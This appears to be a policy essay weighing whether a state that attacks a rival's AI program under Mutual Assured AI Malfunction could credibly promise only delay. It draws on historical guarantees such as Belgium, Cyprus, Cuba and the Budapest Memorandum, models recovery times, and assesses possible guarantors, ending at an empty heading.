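Walter's table lists Vietnam as a war with no guarantee, because a weak guarantee must be public to count. Before the Paris agreement of January 1973, President Richard Nixon privately promised South Vietnam's president that the United States would respond "with full force" if North Vietnam broke the agreement. Congress cut off money for American combat in the region that August, and North Vietnam won the war in 1975. Excluding Nixon's promise fits the theory, because a secret promise is easy to abandon, but it means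 that the perfect record covers only guarantees that had already met a test of seriousness.

Later research gives guarantees a smaller role. In *Committing to Peace* (2001), Walter pairs security guarantees with guaranteed shares of power in the first postwar government, and treats outside verification as a possible substitute for enforcement. In *Why Peace Endures*, Caplan (2017) cites a study by Hartzell, Hoddie and Rothchild that associated the most durable settlements with third-party guarantees, territorial autonomy, a long war and a democratic past. He also notes that scholars don't agree on what makes peace last.

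Some evidence suggests that soldiers reassure more than promises do. *External Intervention in Civil Wars* (2022), a doctoral thesis at King's College London, finds that a promised guarantee is less effective than deployed forces with a mandate to intervene. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* questions whether forceful guarantees are necessary at all. El Salvador's civil war ended in 1992 with UN observers in the country but no foreign force able to fight either army.

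### Fortna's evidence from wars between states

Limited strikes happen between states, so the work of the political scientist Page Fortna is more relevant. Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) examines 48 ceasefires between pairs of states since the Second World War. It tests whether the content of an agreement helps to keep the peace, or whether states that were going to keep the peace anyway simply sign better agreements. It uses hazard analysis, which estimates how different conditions change the risk that fighting will resume at any given time.

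To separate the two, Fortna controls for other influences on the risk of a new war, including how decisively the last one ended, how destructive it was and how strong the two sides were. Peace still lasted longer after stronger agreements. The measures that affected its duration include demilitarized zones, peacekeepers, joint commissions to settle disputes and explicit third-party guarantees.

These controls make the result more convincing than a simple comparison, but, as in the studies of mediation, they cannot account for how much the two governments privately wanted peace. Guarantees also tend to come with other safeguards, so it is hard to tell how much a guarantee would achieve alone. An article about the Gaza ceasefire on the political science site Good Authority explains that demilitarized zones make accidental clashes less likely, while guarantees from outside powers, such as the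 United States and Gulf states, can reassure each side that it will be protected if the other attacks.

### Why a great power is a different case

Walter writes that a guarantor needs "equal or greater force" than the side it may have to punish. The guarantors in the data easily met that condition. Syria could occupy Lebanon, Britain was much stronger than either side in Rhodesia, and the United States could restrain the Dominican Republic. Most ceasefires in Fortna's study followed wars between regional powers, such as India and Pakistan or Israel and its neighbours, which larger states could pressure.

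If the striker is the United States, Russia or China, only another great power has comparable force. Using it would risk a nuclear war, so the guarantor may lose more by acting than by abandoning the target. A great power can also veto UN penalties and retaliate against countries that impose their own. The statistical findings show that guarantees can work when the guarantor is stronger than the striker, but almost no guarantor can meet that condition here.

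Part of Walter's argument does apply to limited strikes. Walter thinks that states usually need guarantees less than rebels do, because states keep their armies after making peace and can fight again if the other side cheats. But a state loses that protection as a striker destroys its air defences and missiles, much as rebels do when they hand in their weapons. As this happens, the state needs a guarantee more, and the striker has more to gain from going further.

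### Belgium in 1870 and 1914

In 1839 Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia guaranteed Belgium's independence and permanent neutrality. They did not say what they would do if one of them attacked Belgium.

When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, the British prime minister, William Gladstone, signed matching treaties with both. If either army violated Belgian neutrality, Britain would join the other in defending Belgium. The promise lasted until a year after the peace and did not require Britain to fight outside Belgium. Neither side invaded Belgium, even when the Prussians surrounded a French army at Sedan, a few miles from the border. Both had other reasons to stay out, but the treaties were unusually clear about what would bring Britain in, and British help could have decided a war between two fairly equal powers.

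Britain made no such arrangement in 1914. On 29 July the cabinet concluded that policy rather than legal obligation would determine its response to an invasion of Belgium. Three days later, the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, declined to tell the German ambassador whether Britain would stay neutral if Germany left Belgium alone. Germany therefore could not be sure that invading Belgium would bring Britain into the war, or that leaving Belgium alone would keep Britain out.

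On 2 August 1914 Germany asked Belgium to let its army through to France. It promised to respect Belgium's independence, pay for any damage and leave once peace came. Germany was promising limited aims while preparing to break its own guarantee to Belgium. Belgium refused, Germany invaded on 4 August, and Britain declared war that night. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, complained to the British ambassador that Britain was going to war over "a scrap of paper".

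German commanders had expected that Britain might fight, but they planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before a British army of around 100,000 men could make much difference. The gain from invading therefore looked far larger than the penalty. The guarantee still mattered to Belgium, because Britain fought for four years and Belgium regained its independence, though it spent most of that time under occupation.

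Belgium was right to doubt Germany's promise of August 1914. In September, with German armies deep inside France, Bethmann Hollweg's office drew up war aims that would have reduced Belgium to a vassal state. The quick advance had made the promise easy to abandon, whether or not it had been sincere.

### Cyprus and the guarantor that invaded

The Cyprus agreements of 1960 fixed one weakness of the Belgian guarantee by allowing each guarantor to act alone. Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the new republic's independence and its constitution, which divided power between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. Article IV of their treaty, reproduced in the Greek Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Treaty of Guarantee* (2024), required the three powers to consult each other about any breach. If they could not act together, each could act with "the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" that the treaty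 had created.

The treaty does not say whether "action" includes military force. According to a commentary in the Cyprus Mail, *How Cyprus paid the price of vague wording*, this treaty article was the main reason Archbishop Makarios, the Greek Cypriot leader, was reluctant to sign the earlier agreements.

On 15 July 1974 the military government in Greece backed a coup against Makarios, the president of Cyprus, so one of the guarantors had helped to cause the breach. Turkey's prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, flew to London to propose joint action. Britain had troops at two bases on the island but declined. Turkey landed its own forces on 20 July, citing Article IV of the Treaty of Guarantee.

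Within three days the coup's leader had resigned and the Greek military government was collapsing. If Turkey's only aim had been to reverse the coup, it had largely succeeded. In mid-August, after talks in Geneva failed, the Turkish army advanced again and took more than a third of the island, and Turkish troops have stayed there since. Turkey argued that Turkish Cypriots were still in danger and that the power-sharing constitution had already broken down in 1963. Both points have some force, but dividing the island did not restore the order of 1960.

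Geopolitical Monitor takes Cyprus as a warning against guarantors that oppose each other and against clauses that let one of them use force alone. But a guarantor that needs the others' consent, while unable to abuse the guarantee, is also unable to enforce it when one of the others is responsible for the breach. A narrower clause could have let Turkey act alone while limiting how long its troops could stay. Someone would still have had to enforce that limit, and Britain and Greece did not force the troops out.

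### Why the American pledge on Cuba held

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and imposed a naval blockade. U Thant, the acting UN secretary-general, asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to keep his ships away from the blockade line for a short time, and asked President John F. Kennedy to avoid a confrontation at sea. Both agreed. Thant's appeal let each leader show restraint at the UN's request rather than his opponent's.

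On 27 October Kennedy offered to end the blockade and give assurances against an invasion of Cuba if the Soviet Union removed the weapons under UN supervision. Khrushchev accepted the next day. Kennedy also secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. U Thant then flew to Havana to arrange the inspections, but Fidel Castro, whom neither side had consulted, refused to admit inspectors. The United States instead counted the departing missiles from aircraft and ships as Soviet crews uncovered them on deck.

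The inspections never took place, so Kennedy could say that his condition had not been met, and he never made the pledge a formal treaty. The Nixon administration nevertheless confirmed the understanding in 1970. The United States did not invade, though it kept up its economic embargo and its covert campaign against Castro, neither of which the pledge covered.

Soviet power is part of the explanation. Khrushchev could have answered an invasion of Cuba by moving against West Berlin, and a Soviet brigade stayed on the island as a tripwire. Even a small chance of nuclear war was a strong deterrent. In the breach test, a penalty of 1,000 outweighs a gain of 30 if the chance of incurring it is a little over 3%.

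The United States also had much less reason to invade once the missiles had left, while Cuba still had a large army that would have made an occupation bloody. A successful air campaign, by contrast, leaves the target easier to attack. The United States still did not invade for decades after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, when no great power was protecting Cuba. This suggests that the pledge held largely because the United States did not think an invasion was worthwhile.

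The Soviet guarantee to Cuba nearly caused the war it was supposed to prevent. Khrushchev said he had sent the missiles to protect Cuba. At the height of the crisis, Castro ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American aircraft and urged Khrushchev to use nuclear weapons first if the Americans invaded. This alarmed Khrushchev enough that he reached a settlement with the United States without consulting Castro.

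### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, although Russia kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads, and on 5 December 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum with it in Budapest, promising to respect its borders and not to use force against it. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" in the English text because "guarantees" would have suggested a military commitment like NATO's.

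The Budapest Memorandum required the signatories to seek help for Ukraine from the Security Council, where Russia had a veto, only if an aggressor used or threatened to use nuclear weapons. For other disputes, the signatories promised to consult one another. The memorandum set no penalty for a breach, named no one to determine whether one had occurred, and obliged no one to act.

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and stayed away when Britain and the United States invited it to consultations with Ukraine. President Vladimir Putin suggested that the change of government in Kyiv had created a new state to which Russia had made no promises. The excuse was weak, but the agreement provided no judge to reject it.

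Western governments did eventually punish Russia. After the full-scale invasion of February 2022, they froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons. But they had not committed to these measures in advance, and their response in 2014 had been much milder. In December 2021, President Joe Biden had also ruled out sending American troops to fight for Ukraine. A penalty can deter only if the striker expects it, and Putin, who seems to have counted on a quick victory, had little reason to expect one this large.

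The experience affects what Ukraine now asks for. Soldatenko's *In the Shadow of the Minsk Agreements* (2025) argues that Ukraine will need security guarantees to commit to a ceasefire with Russia.

### The ceasefire mechanism in Lebanon

The ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon of 27 November 2024 had a standing body to deal with violations, unlike the Budapest Memorandum. The United States chaired the body, and the other members were France, Israel, Lebanon and the UN peacekeeping force. Lebanon agreed to prevent attacks by Hezbollah, the armed group that had been fighting Israel. Israel agreed to stop offensive operations in Lebanon and withdraw its troops within 60 days. Both kept the right to defend themselves.

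Israel continued to strike, saying Hezbollah was breaking the agreement by rebuilding its forces. Within days, Israeli media reported that France had counted 52 Israeli violations. Israel kept troops at five positions inside Lebanon after an extended deadline for withdrawal passed in February 2025.

By the ceasefire's first anniversary, UN peacekeepers had recorded more than 7,500 violations of Lebanese airspace and almost 2,500 violations on the ground. The airspace figure includes surveillance flights, so it overstates the number of attacks. The death toll is better evidence of attacks. Lebanon's health ministry counted more than 330 people killed by Israeli fire in that year, and the UN human rights office had verified that at least 127 of the dead were civilians. Hezbollah fired at Israel very rarely in the same period, but it refused to give up its weapons across the country, though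 Israel and the United States said the agreement required it to do so.

The members of the mechanism could see what was happening. The United States, as Israel's main arms supplier, had ample means to punish a breach, but it had little reason to do so because it largely shared Israel's view of Hezbollah. The right of self-defence also gave Israel an argument for almost any strike, since the agreement did not say how imminent a threat had to be. France was more critical, but Israel depended on it much less.

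The ceasefire had some value, because the bombing in its first year was far below the level of autumn 2024. But the mechanism put real pressure only on the weaker side, so it did not meet Walter's condition that a guarantor be ready to punish whichever party breaks the treaty. In June 2026, the Islamabad Memorandum had to include another promise to end the fighting in Lebanon.

### Guarantees short of an alliance

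Whether a guarantee needs the backing of a great power's rival depends on how much the great power would gain by breaking its promise. Suppose a group of smaller states threatens trade sanctions that would inflict a loss of 20, and the great power sees an 80% chance that they will follow through. Its expected loss is 16, which is enough to deter it if it would gain 10 by breaking the promise, but not if it would gain 30. If it would lose 100 from its rival entering the war, the rival's threat could deter it even when the gain is 30, as long as it sees a little over a 30% chance that the rival will fight.

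An ally that the striker depends on can sometimes punish a breach in place of a rival, as the United States did when it forced Britain out of Egypt in 1956. The United States, China and Russia depend less on any single partner than Britain did. A group of their trading partners could do more damage, but each member would be tempted to leave the sanctions to the others.

The striker could also put something of its own at risk, for instance by depositing money with a third country that would pay it to the target after a breach. The third country would need to resist pressure from the striker, which Qatar could not do when Washington wanted Iran's oil revenue frozen again in 2023. Even then, a government confident of removing its enemy may be willing to lose the deposit.

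A standing alliance with the rival is stronger, but the striker may see it as a new threat. The Soviet missiles in Cuba gave the United States its best reason to attack the island. A striker that learns such an alliance is being negotiated may also attack before it takes effect. And the rival will want something in return, perhaps bases or a say in the target's foreign policy.

Gladstone's treaties of 1870 are the best model of something in between. Britain promised to fight only if an army entered Belgium, only inside Belgium, and only until a year after the war. It offered France and Prussia the same terms, so neither could treat the promise as a plot against it. But the promise was still an alliance with the striker's enemy, though one that would begin only with a breach, and it needed a guarantor strong enough to change the result of the war. A weaker guarantee is unlikely to restrain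 a great power with much to gain from going further.

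## What a strike to delay an AI program would have to promise

In 1870 Britain could specify that invading Belgium would bring it into the Franco-Prussian War, because everyone knew where Belgium's border ran. If a state attacks a rival's AI program and promises to go no further than delaying it, no equally clear boundary marks when it has broken that promise.

### How MAIM is meant to work

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, could overpower all its rivals. If the state lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would therefore sabotage such a project before it succeeded, and a government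 that expects sabotage has less reason to start one.

The plan starts with espionage, to learn how far a rival has got. A worried state could then covertly spoil a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centers, the buildings that house the chips, and then attack them physically, though the three authors think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. The last step is to threaten assets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that gradual escalation gives the target a chance to back down. But a state may also escalate only because its earlier attacks failed, and the target cannot easily tell the difference.

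To keep the attacks contained, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that states should avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that supporters of MAIM should want data centers to have less than the strongest cybersecurity, so that a rival can stop a project without missiles.

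These measures would limit the damage from one attack, but not the number of attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM would hold off dangerous projects for "some years", until states can move to a more stable arrangement. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They published this in September 2025, three months after Washington had told Tehran that its strikes were a one-off. The United States attacked Iran again the following February. The second war had wider aims than the first, so the comparison is imperfect, but the second attack is not an encouraging precedent for a promise to strike only once.

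### Complying with a threat like this

Most of the debate about MAIM is about whether a rival would believe the threat. The promise that goes with it has received less attention, and some arguments that strengthen the threat weaken the promise.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would work even if nobody could trace the sabotage, because the risk of losing a project deters a government no matter who is responsible. But a striker that hides its part in an attack cannot promise to stop without admitting to it. It could confess privately through an intermediary, as long as it trusted the target not to publish the message. If the target suspects two rivals, a promise from one does not protect it from the other. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney expect attacks to become harder to trace as AI systems learn to imitate another country's code and methods.

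The target also has to know what it must avoid. The clearest line MAIM's supporters have drawn is the "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement and design their own successors. MIRI objects that developers approach this point in small steps, since a model that is better at programming is usually also more useful for AI research. Wildeford and Delaney make the same objection and doubt that a rival could tell which step crossed the line.

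Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Vagueness can make a rival cautious, but it also leaves a government that wants to comply unsure whether it has done enough, and it allows the striker to decide afterwards that the target crossed the line. Hendrycks and Khoja would reduce this uncertainty through continuing talks, and they think that small early attacks could show where a state's limits lie, though the target would then have to suffer an attack to learn them.

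Even a target that knows exactly what to avoid may see little benefit in avoiding it. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that halting an AI program leaves a state about as badly off as a successful attack would, because it loses the program either way. If so, a promise to spare states that comply gives them little reason to comply.

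The objection is strongest when the striker demands an end to all advanced AI development. A state that gave up only fully automated AI research would keep its data centers and the products that run on them. Because an attack could destroy both, the striker's promise of restraint is worth more to the target when the striker demands less.

### Why delay has no natural end

The 1991 coalition achieved its stated aim when Iraqi troops left Kuwait, but the delay from a strike on an AI program ends when the program recovers, which is also when the striker has most reason to attack again. So the striker may truthfully say that it wants only delay and still be planning a series of attacks.

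MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a determined state. Developers watch training runs closely, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. A similar weapon against AI would have to work on different kinds of chips held by different companies. MIRI also describes tabletop exercises in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects, and both still advanced, but more slowly. The author had not yet seen even physical strikes stop AI development in a game, but acknowledges that the sample is small.

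Hendrycks and Khoja have more confidence in sabotage. The largest data centers cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. But this would also only delay a program, and whether the delay would be long enough depends on what the striker hopes to do with the time.

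Repeated attacks change the target's choice even if it has no doubts about the striker's aims. In the earlier belief test, the target lost 10 from a limited strike and 40 from fighting back, so it holds back if it expects one strike. If it expects five, it would lose 50 by holding back, so it fights even though it is certain that the striker only wants a delay.

### How long the loss of 60% of a program's chips would last

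Suppose a strike destroys 60% of an AI program's computing power. The remaining 40% would have to become 2.5 times as productive to do the same work as before. If the program cannot replace any chips and has to rely on more efficient methods, and if these raise its output per chip by a factor of g each year, recovery takes

ln 2.5 / ln g years.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimates g from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold gain each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to yearly gains of about 5.3-fold down to 1.8-fold.

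A sixfold gain is just beyond the fast end of that range, so it is an assumption rather than a measured rate. Such a gain could occur if AI systems sped up the research. A program would also reach it by tripling its efficiency in a year and doubling its remaining stock of chips.

| Yearly gain | Time to recover from the loss of 60% | Strikes needed to keep the program below its original level for five years |
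|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 19 months | 4 |
| Threefold | 10 months | 6 |
| Sixfold | 6 months | 10 |

The last column assumes every strike destroys 60% of what the program has at the time. Later strikes would probably destroy a smaller share, because the target would scatter and protect its remaining chips.

The example leaves out several ways the target could shorten the delay. It could buy or build new chips, or take chips away from its customers. If a company had used only 40% of its chips for research before the attack, it could restore its research to full strength at once by shutting down everything else, though it would lose most of its income.

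Other omitted factors would lengthen the delay. Researchers find more efficient methods partly by running experiments, and they would have fewer chips to run them on. The striker might also destroy power stations or chip factories, or kill researchers. A program that has recovered to where it was on the day of the attack is still behind where it would have been without the attack. The efficiency estimates come from tests of how well models predict text, and progress towards superintelligence may follow a different course.

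A delay of this length could still matter to a striker. Delaney treats six months as the shortest delay that counts as a real effect, and estimates a roughly 25% chance that threats or attacks will slow American AI development by at least that much. Delaney got this figure by multiplying three personal estimates, so it is more useful as a summary of Delaney's reasoning than as a forecast.

The program's recovery also changes the breach test. Suppose a second attack would be worth only 10 to the striker just after the first, because the program has already stalled, and that its value rises to 40 by the time the program recovers. An expected penalty of 35, as in the earlier example, deters the striker at first but becomes too small shortly before the program regains its original strength. This happens within ten months if the yearly gain is threefold, and within six months if it is sixfold.

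A few months without another strike are poor evidence that the striker will keep its word, because a striker that intended to strike again would also wait until there was something worth destroying.

### The striker's own program

A strike to delay an AI program also changes who is ahead. If two programs are equal and one loses 60% of its chips, the other has 2.5 times as much computing power. If both then improve at the same rate, the gap is still there when the damaged program has recovered. A striker that only wanted to prevent a dangerous project gains the same lead as one that wanted to win the race.

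Hendrycks and Khoja see sabotage as self-defence against a state that seeks total dominance. This is plausible when the attacker is behind the leading state and does not overtake it. But in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller notes that a preventive attack could also appeal to a state that has already developed highly capable AI and wants to stay ahead. The two attacks could hit the same buildings, and each government would call its own attack defensive.

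The target would learn more from what the striker does with its own program. Delaney expects that the United States would escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. But a Chinese government worried enough about superintelligence to attack would probably also accept limits on its own development in return for an American slowdown.

A state that attacked another's AI program could promise to freeze its own most advanced AI work for as long as the target's program was down, giving up the lead the attack had created. A state seeking dominance would lose far more from such a freeze than one seeking only delay, so the freeze would be evidence of limited aims, much as accepting the burdens of a UN mandate is. The target would have to be able to verify the freeze, and private companies that had paid for the chips used in the frozen work would object strongly.

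The striker may also become so strong that no earlier promise binds it. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do before it gained decisive military superiority through AI that would bind it afterwards, which is a severe form of Fearon's commitment problem. The United States could build the restraint into the AI itself, as a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments. The system would also have to block attempts to build a replacement without the rule. Delaney doubts that Washington would accept this.

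Nuclear weapons give some targets a better reason to believe that a delay strike will not end in conquest. In the same collection, Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker would have to find submarines and mobile launchers all at once, despite decoys, and could not test the attack beforehand. China or the United States could therefore lose its lead in AI and still be too dangerous to invade. Fearon adds that even coercive threats against a nuclear state have limits, because it can respond by raising the risk of nuclear war.

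This is reassuring only if the target's leaders share Fearon's view. Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about advanced AI than on what it can do, and a government that thought its deterrent was about to fail might act before it knew whether that was true. Nuclear weapons are also less useful against a series of small attacks, since few such attacks would justify a nuclear war. A target without nuclear weapons has no comparable protection.

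### Data centers that also serve banks and armies

The same data center may train AI models, process bank payments and run military software. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* notes that Ukraine's battlefield management system, Delta, runs on commercial cloud services, which are computing power rented over the internet. It also notes that Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts the Maven Smart System, which the American armed forces use.

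An attack on such a site might therefore delay an AI program and make it harder for the target to follow what the striker's forces do next. A state planning a large war could begin the same way. Delaney observes that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack may look more escalatory than the striker intends.

The weakness of sabotage could also lead the striker to widen its aims. MIRI argues that a few months' delay may not deter a state that hopes for world dominance, so the striker might have to threaten other things its rival values. A government that at first meant to threaten only one training run could end up threatening the power grid.

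MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. That line would be easier to observe, which would help a target know what to avoid. But enforcing it would mean attacking or closing more of the ordinary economy, so the target would find the promise of limited aims harder to believe.

### The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers

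On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the strikes caused fires and power cuts, and firefighting did further damage. RUSI attributes damage at a third AWS site, in Bahrain, to debris from a nearby strike. People in the Emirates lost access to banking, payment and food-delivery services, and the sites there were still not working normally on 11 March.

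These were wartime attacks on commercial sites, and nothing in Iran's explanation suggests that it was trying to slow the development of advanced AI. The Revolutionary Guards told state media that they wanted to identify the centers' role in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". The Iranian news agency Tasnim then published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia.

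RUSI suggests that Iran may also have wanted to discourage foreign investment in the Gulf states, disrupt daily life, and hurt American technology companies, whose shares matter to the US stock market. Iran may have hoped to damage military systems too, but RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used these particular sites. Cloud companies do not publish customer lists, and they can move a customer's work from one building to another.

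The legal analysis also depends on whether the three sites had a military use. Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker may strike a data center only if the site makes an effective contribution to military action and damaging it would bring a definite military advantage. If in doubt, the attacker must treat the site as civilian. Just Security stresses that the attacker must decide this before striking, so it may not attack a building to find out what is inside. There is no public evidence that any army was using the three sites, and American rules generally keep military cloud data in the United States or on Defense Department premises.

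Lawyers disagree about sites that serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel hold that military use can turn the whole building into a lawful target, and that the attacker need not weigh the loss of the civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count that loss and keep it as small as feasible. Just Security reaches no final verdict on the Iranian strikes because too many facts are unknown.

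Just Security does not discuss delay strikes, but the same rules would complicate one. A state that attacked a data center because its models might become dangerous in a few years could struggle to show a definite military advantage, since the law does not allow a speculative one. Its lawyers would have a stronger case if they argued that the site already served the enemy's armed forces, but that would make the attack sound more like the start of a war and less like an attempt to delay research. The state would also need a legal ground for using force at all, a separate question that Just Security leaves aside.

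The strikes show that cheap drones can put large data centers out of action for days. They are weaker evidence about how long an AI program would stay offline. AWS advised its customers to move their work to other regions, which is fairly easy for a banking app and much harder for a large training run that needs many thousands of chips in one place.

### Progress that outsiders cannot see

After a strike meant to delay an AI program, satellite images might show a burned roof, but they would not show whether the target had kept copies of its models elsewhere. Mueller, in a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, expects outsiders to find it difficult to monitor progress in advanced AI precisely. MIRI notes that even developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do, and that its abilities can grow considerably after training, when engineers refine it or connect it to other software.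 Even an attacker that truly wanted only a one-year delay might strike again because it could not tell whether the first strike had achieved that.

The target, like Iraq in the 1990s, might have stopped the forbidden work and be unable to prove it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes an earlier warning by the RAND researchers that under MAIM each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

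Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections to reduce this danger, and they think the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. MIRI calls this reasoning circular. The striker is supposed to threaten an attack if the target crosses a line, but it needs the inspections to know whether the target has crossed it. The striker could threaten something else to get the inspectors in, though that would make its aims even less limited.

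A target that has been attacked once will also want to protect itself from the next attack, perhaps by moving its chips underground or spreading them over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a state refuses transparency and protects its projects despite earlier warnings, its rivals will have ample confirmation of its hostile intentions. But a state that wanted only to survive another strike would take many of the same precautions. If the striker treats them as proof of hostile intent, the target must either stay exposed and trust the promise, or protect itself and risk provoking another attack.

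The RAND researcher Mazarr suggests hiding, dispersing and defending AI facilities. His RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. A country that could recover quickly would depend less on a rival's promise, because a second strike would achieve less. This might be enough to discourage an attack on a single site, but it could also lead a determined rival to launch larger attacks on more of the country.

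### What a stronger promise would contain

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally pledge not to attack each other's AI programs. Such a pledge would be clearer than a promise to do no more than delay a program, since a single attack would break it. Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, and sees the pledges as a base for further measures. A state that had already struck would be trusted even less.

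An attacker that strikes an AI program to delay it would have to promise something more specific than limited aims. It could name the activity that would lead it to attack again, and describe what the target may continue to do. It could rule out attacks on power grids, military networks and people, and accept the same limits on its own research that it sets for the target. Each of these terms would require an attacker with wider aims to give up something useful. The terms would also make it easier to recognize a breach, which any guarantor would need to do.

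The promise should also last longer than the program needs to recover. If recovery takes ten months, a striker gives up almost nothing by promising not to attack for six, because it has little reason to attack a program that is still down. A two-year promise would bind the striker for more than a year after the program had recovered, when it would be tempted to attack again. The longer promise is therefore better evidence of limited aims, but a striker that still feared the program would be reluctant to make it unless it could see what the target was doing in the meantime.

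## Which third party could guarantee that strikes on an AI program stop at delay

A third party could support a striker's promise to only delay an AI program by showing the striker what the target is doing, or by making the striker worse off if it breaks the promise. Whether the third party can do either depends largely on how strong the target is.

The tables below assess the same candidates on four questions, first for a great power and then for a weaker state. The answers are inferences from the earlier cases, not findings from research on AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware but does not address who would run the controls or what would happen after a violation.

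### When the target is the United States or China

Suppose that one of these two countries attacks the other's AI program and promises to go no further than delaying it.

| Candidate | Can it know the striker's aims? | Can it see a breach? | Can it punish one? | Would the target trust it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Very little | Open attacks only | No, because the striker has a veto | Mainly because the target has a veto too |
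| Chip suppliers and host states | No | Open attacks only | Slowly, at great cost to themselves | The United States more than China |
| Mediators | Only what the striker tells them | No | No | As messengers |
| Russia | Perhaps, through spying | Probably | Only by risking nuclear war | China to some extent, the United States hardly at all |
| Technical inspectorate | No | Sabotage, if it can examine the damaged site | No | Only if both countries take part in it |

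The Security Council can do almost nothing to guarantee that strikes stop at delay, because each country can veto both a mandate against itself and any penalty for its own attack.

The states that supply the chip industry look more promising as guarantors. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could in principle threaten to stop supplying a state that broke its promise.

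The suppliers would find it very hard to threaten the United States, because Taiwan relies on American weapons, South Korea relies on American troops, and American customers provide most of TSMC's income. China is easier to threaten, but it would lose less from a cut-off because the suppliers already withhold their best products from it. ASML has never sold China its most advanced machines. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that the best chip China could buy under licence was the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that Chinese firms were ordering few of them. A cut-off would also work slowly against either country, since the chips it already owns would keep running for years.

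Countries that host foreign data centers could switch off the power or seize the buildings. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that these countries may gain leverage over American decisions, because moving the equipment elsewhere would be expensive. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which agreed in 2025 to host advanced American AI data centers, are the most likely to gain it. If they used it against Washington, they would risk losing the investment, their supply of American chips and perhaps American help against Iranian missiles. They may never gain this leverage, because Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

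A rival great power would normally be the strongest guarantor, but the United States and China are each other's main rival. Russia has enough nuclear weapons to deter either of them, but to enforce a guarantee it would have to risk its own destruction over another country's data centers. When Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in November, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

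Mediation had a small test in 2024, when American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland to discuss the dangers of AI. Participants told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, thought Beijing saw any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". A neutral host could not have persuaded China that the proposals were sincere without knowing American plans. Singapore, which trades heavily with both countries, would face the same difficulty.

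### The direct channel between Washington and Beijing

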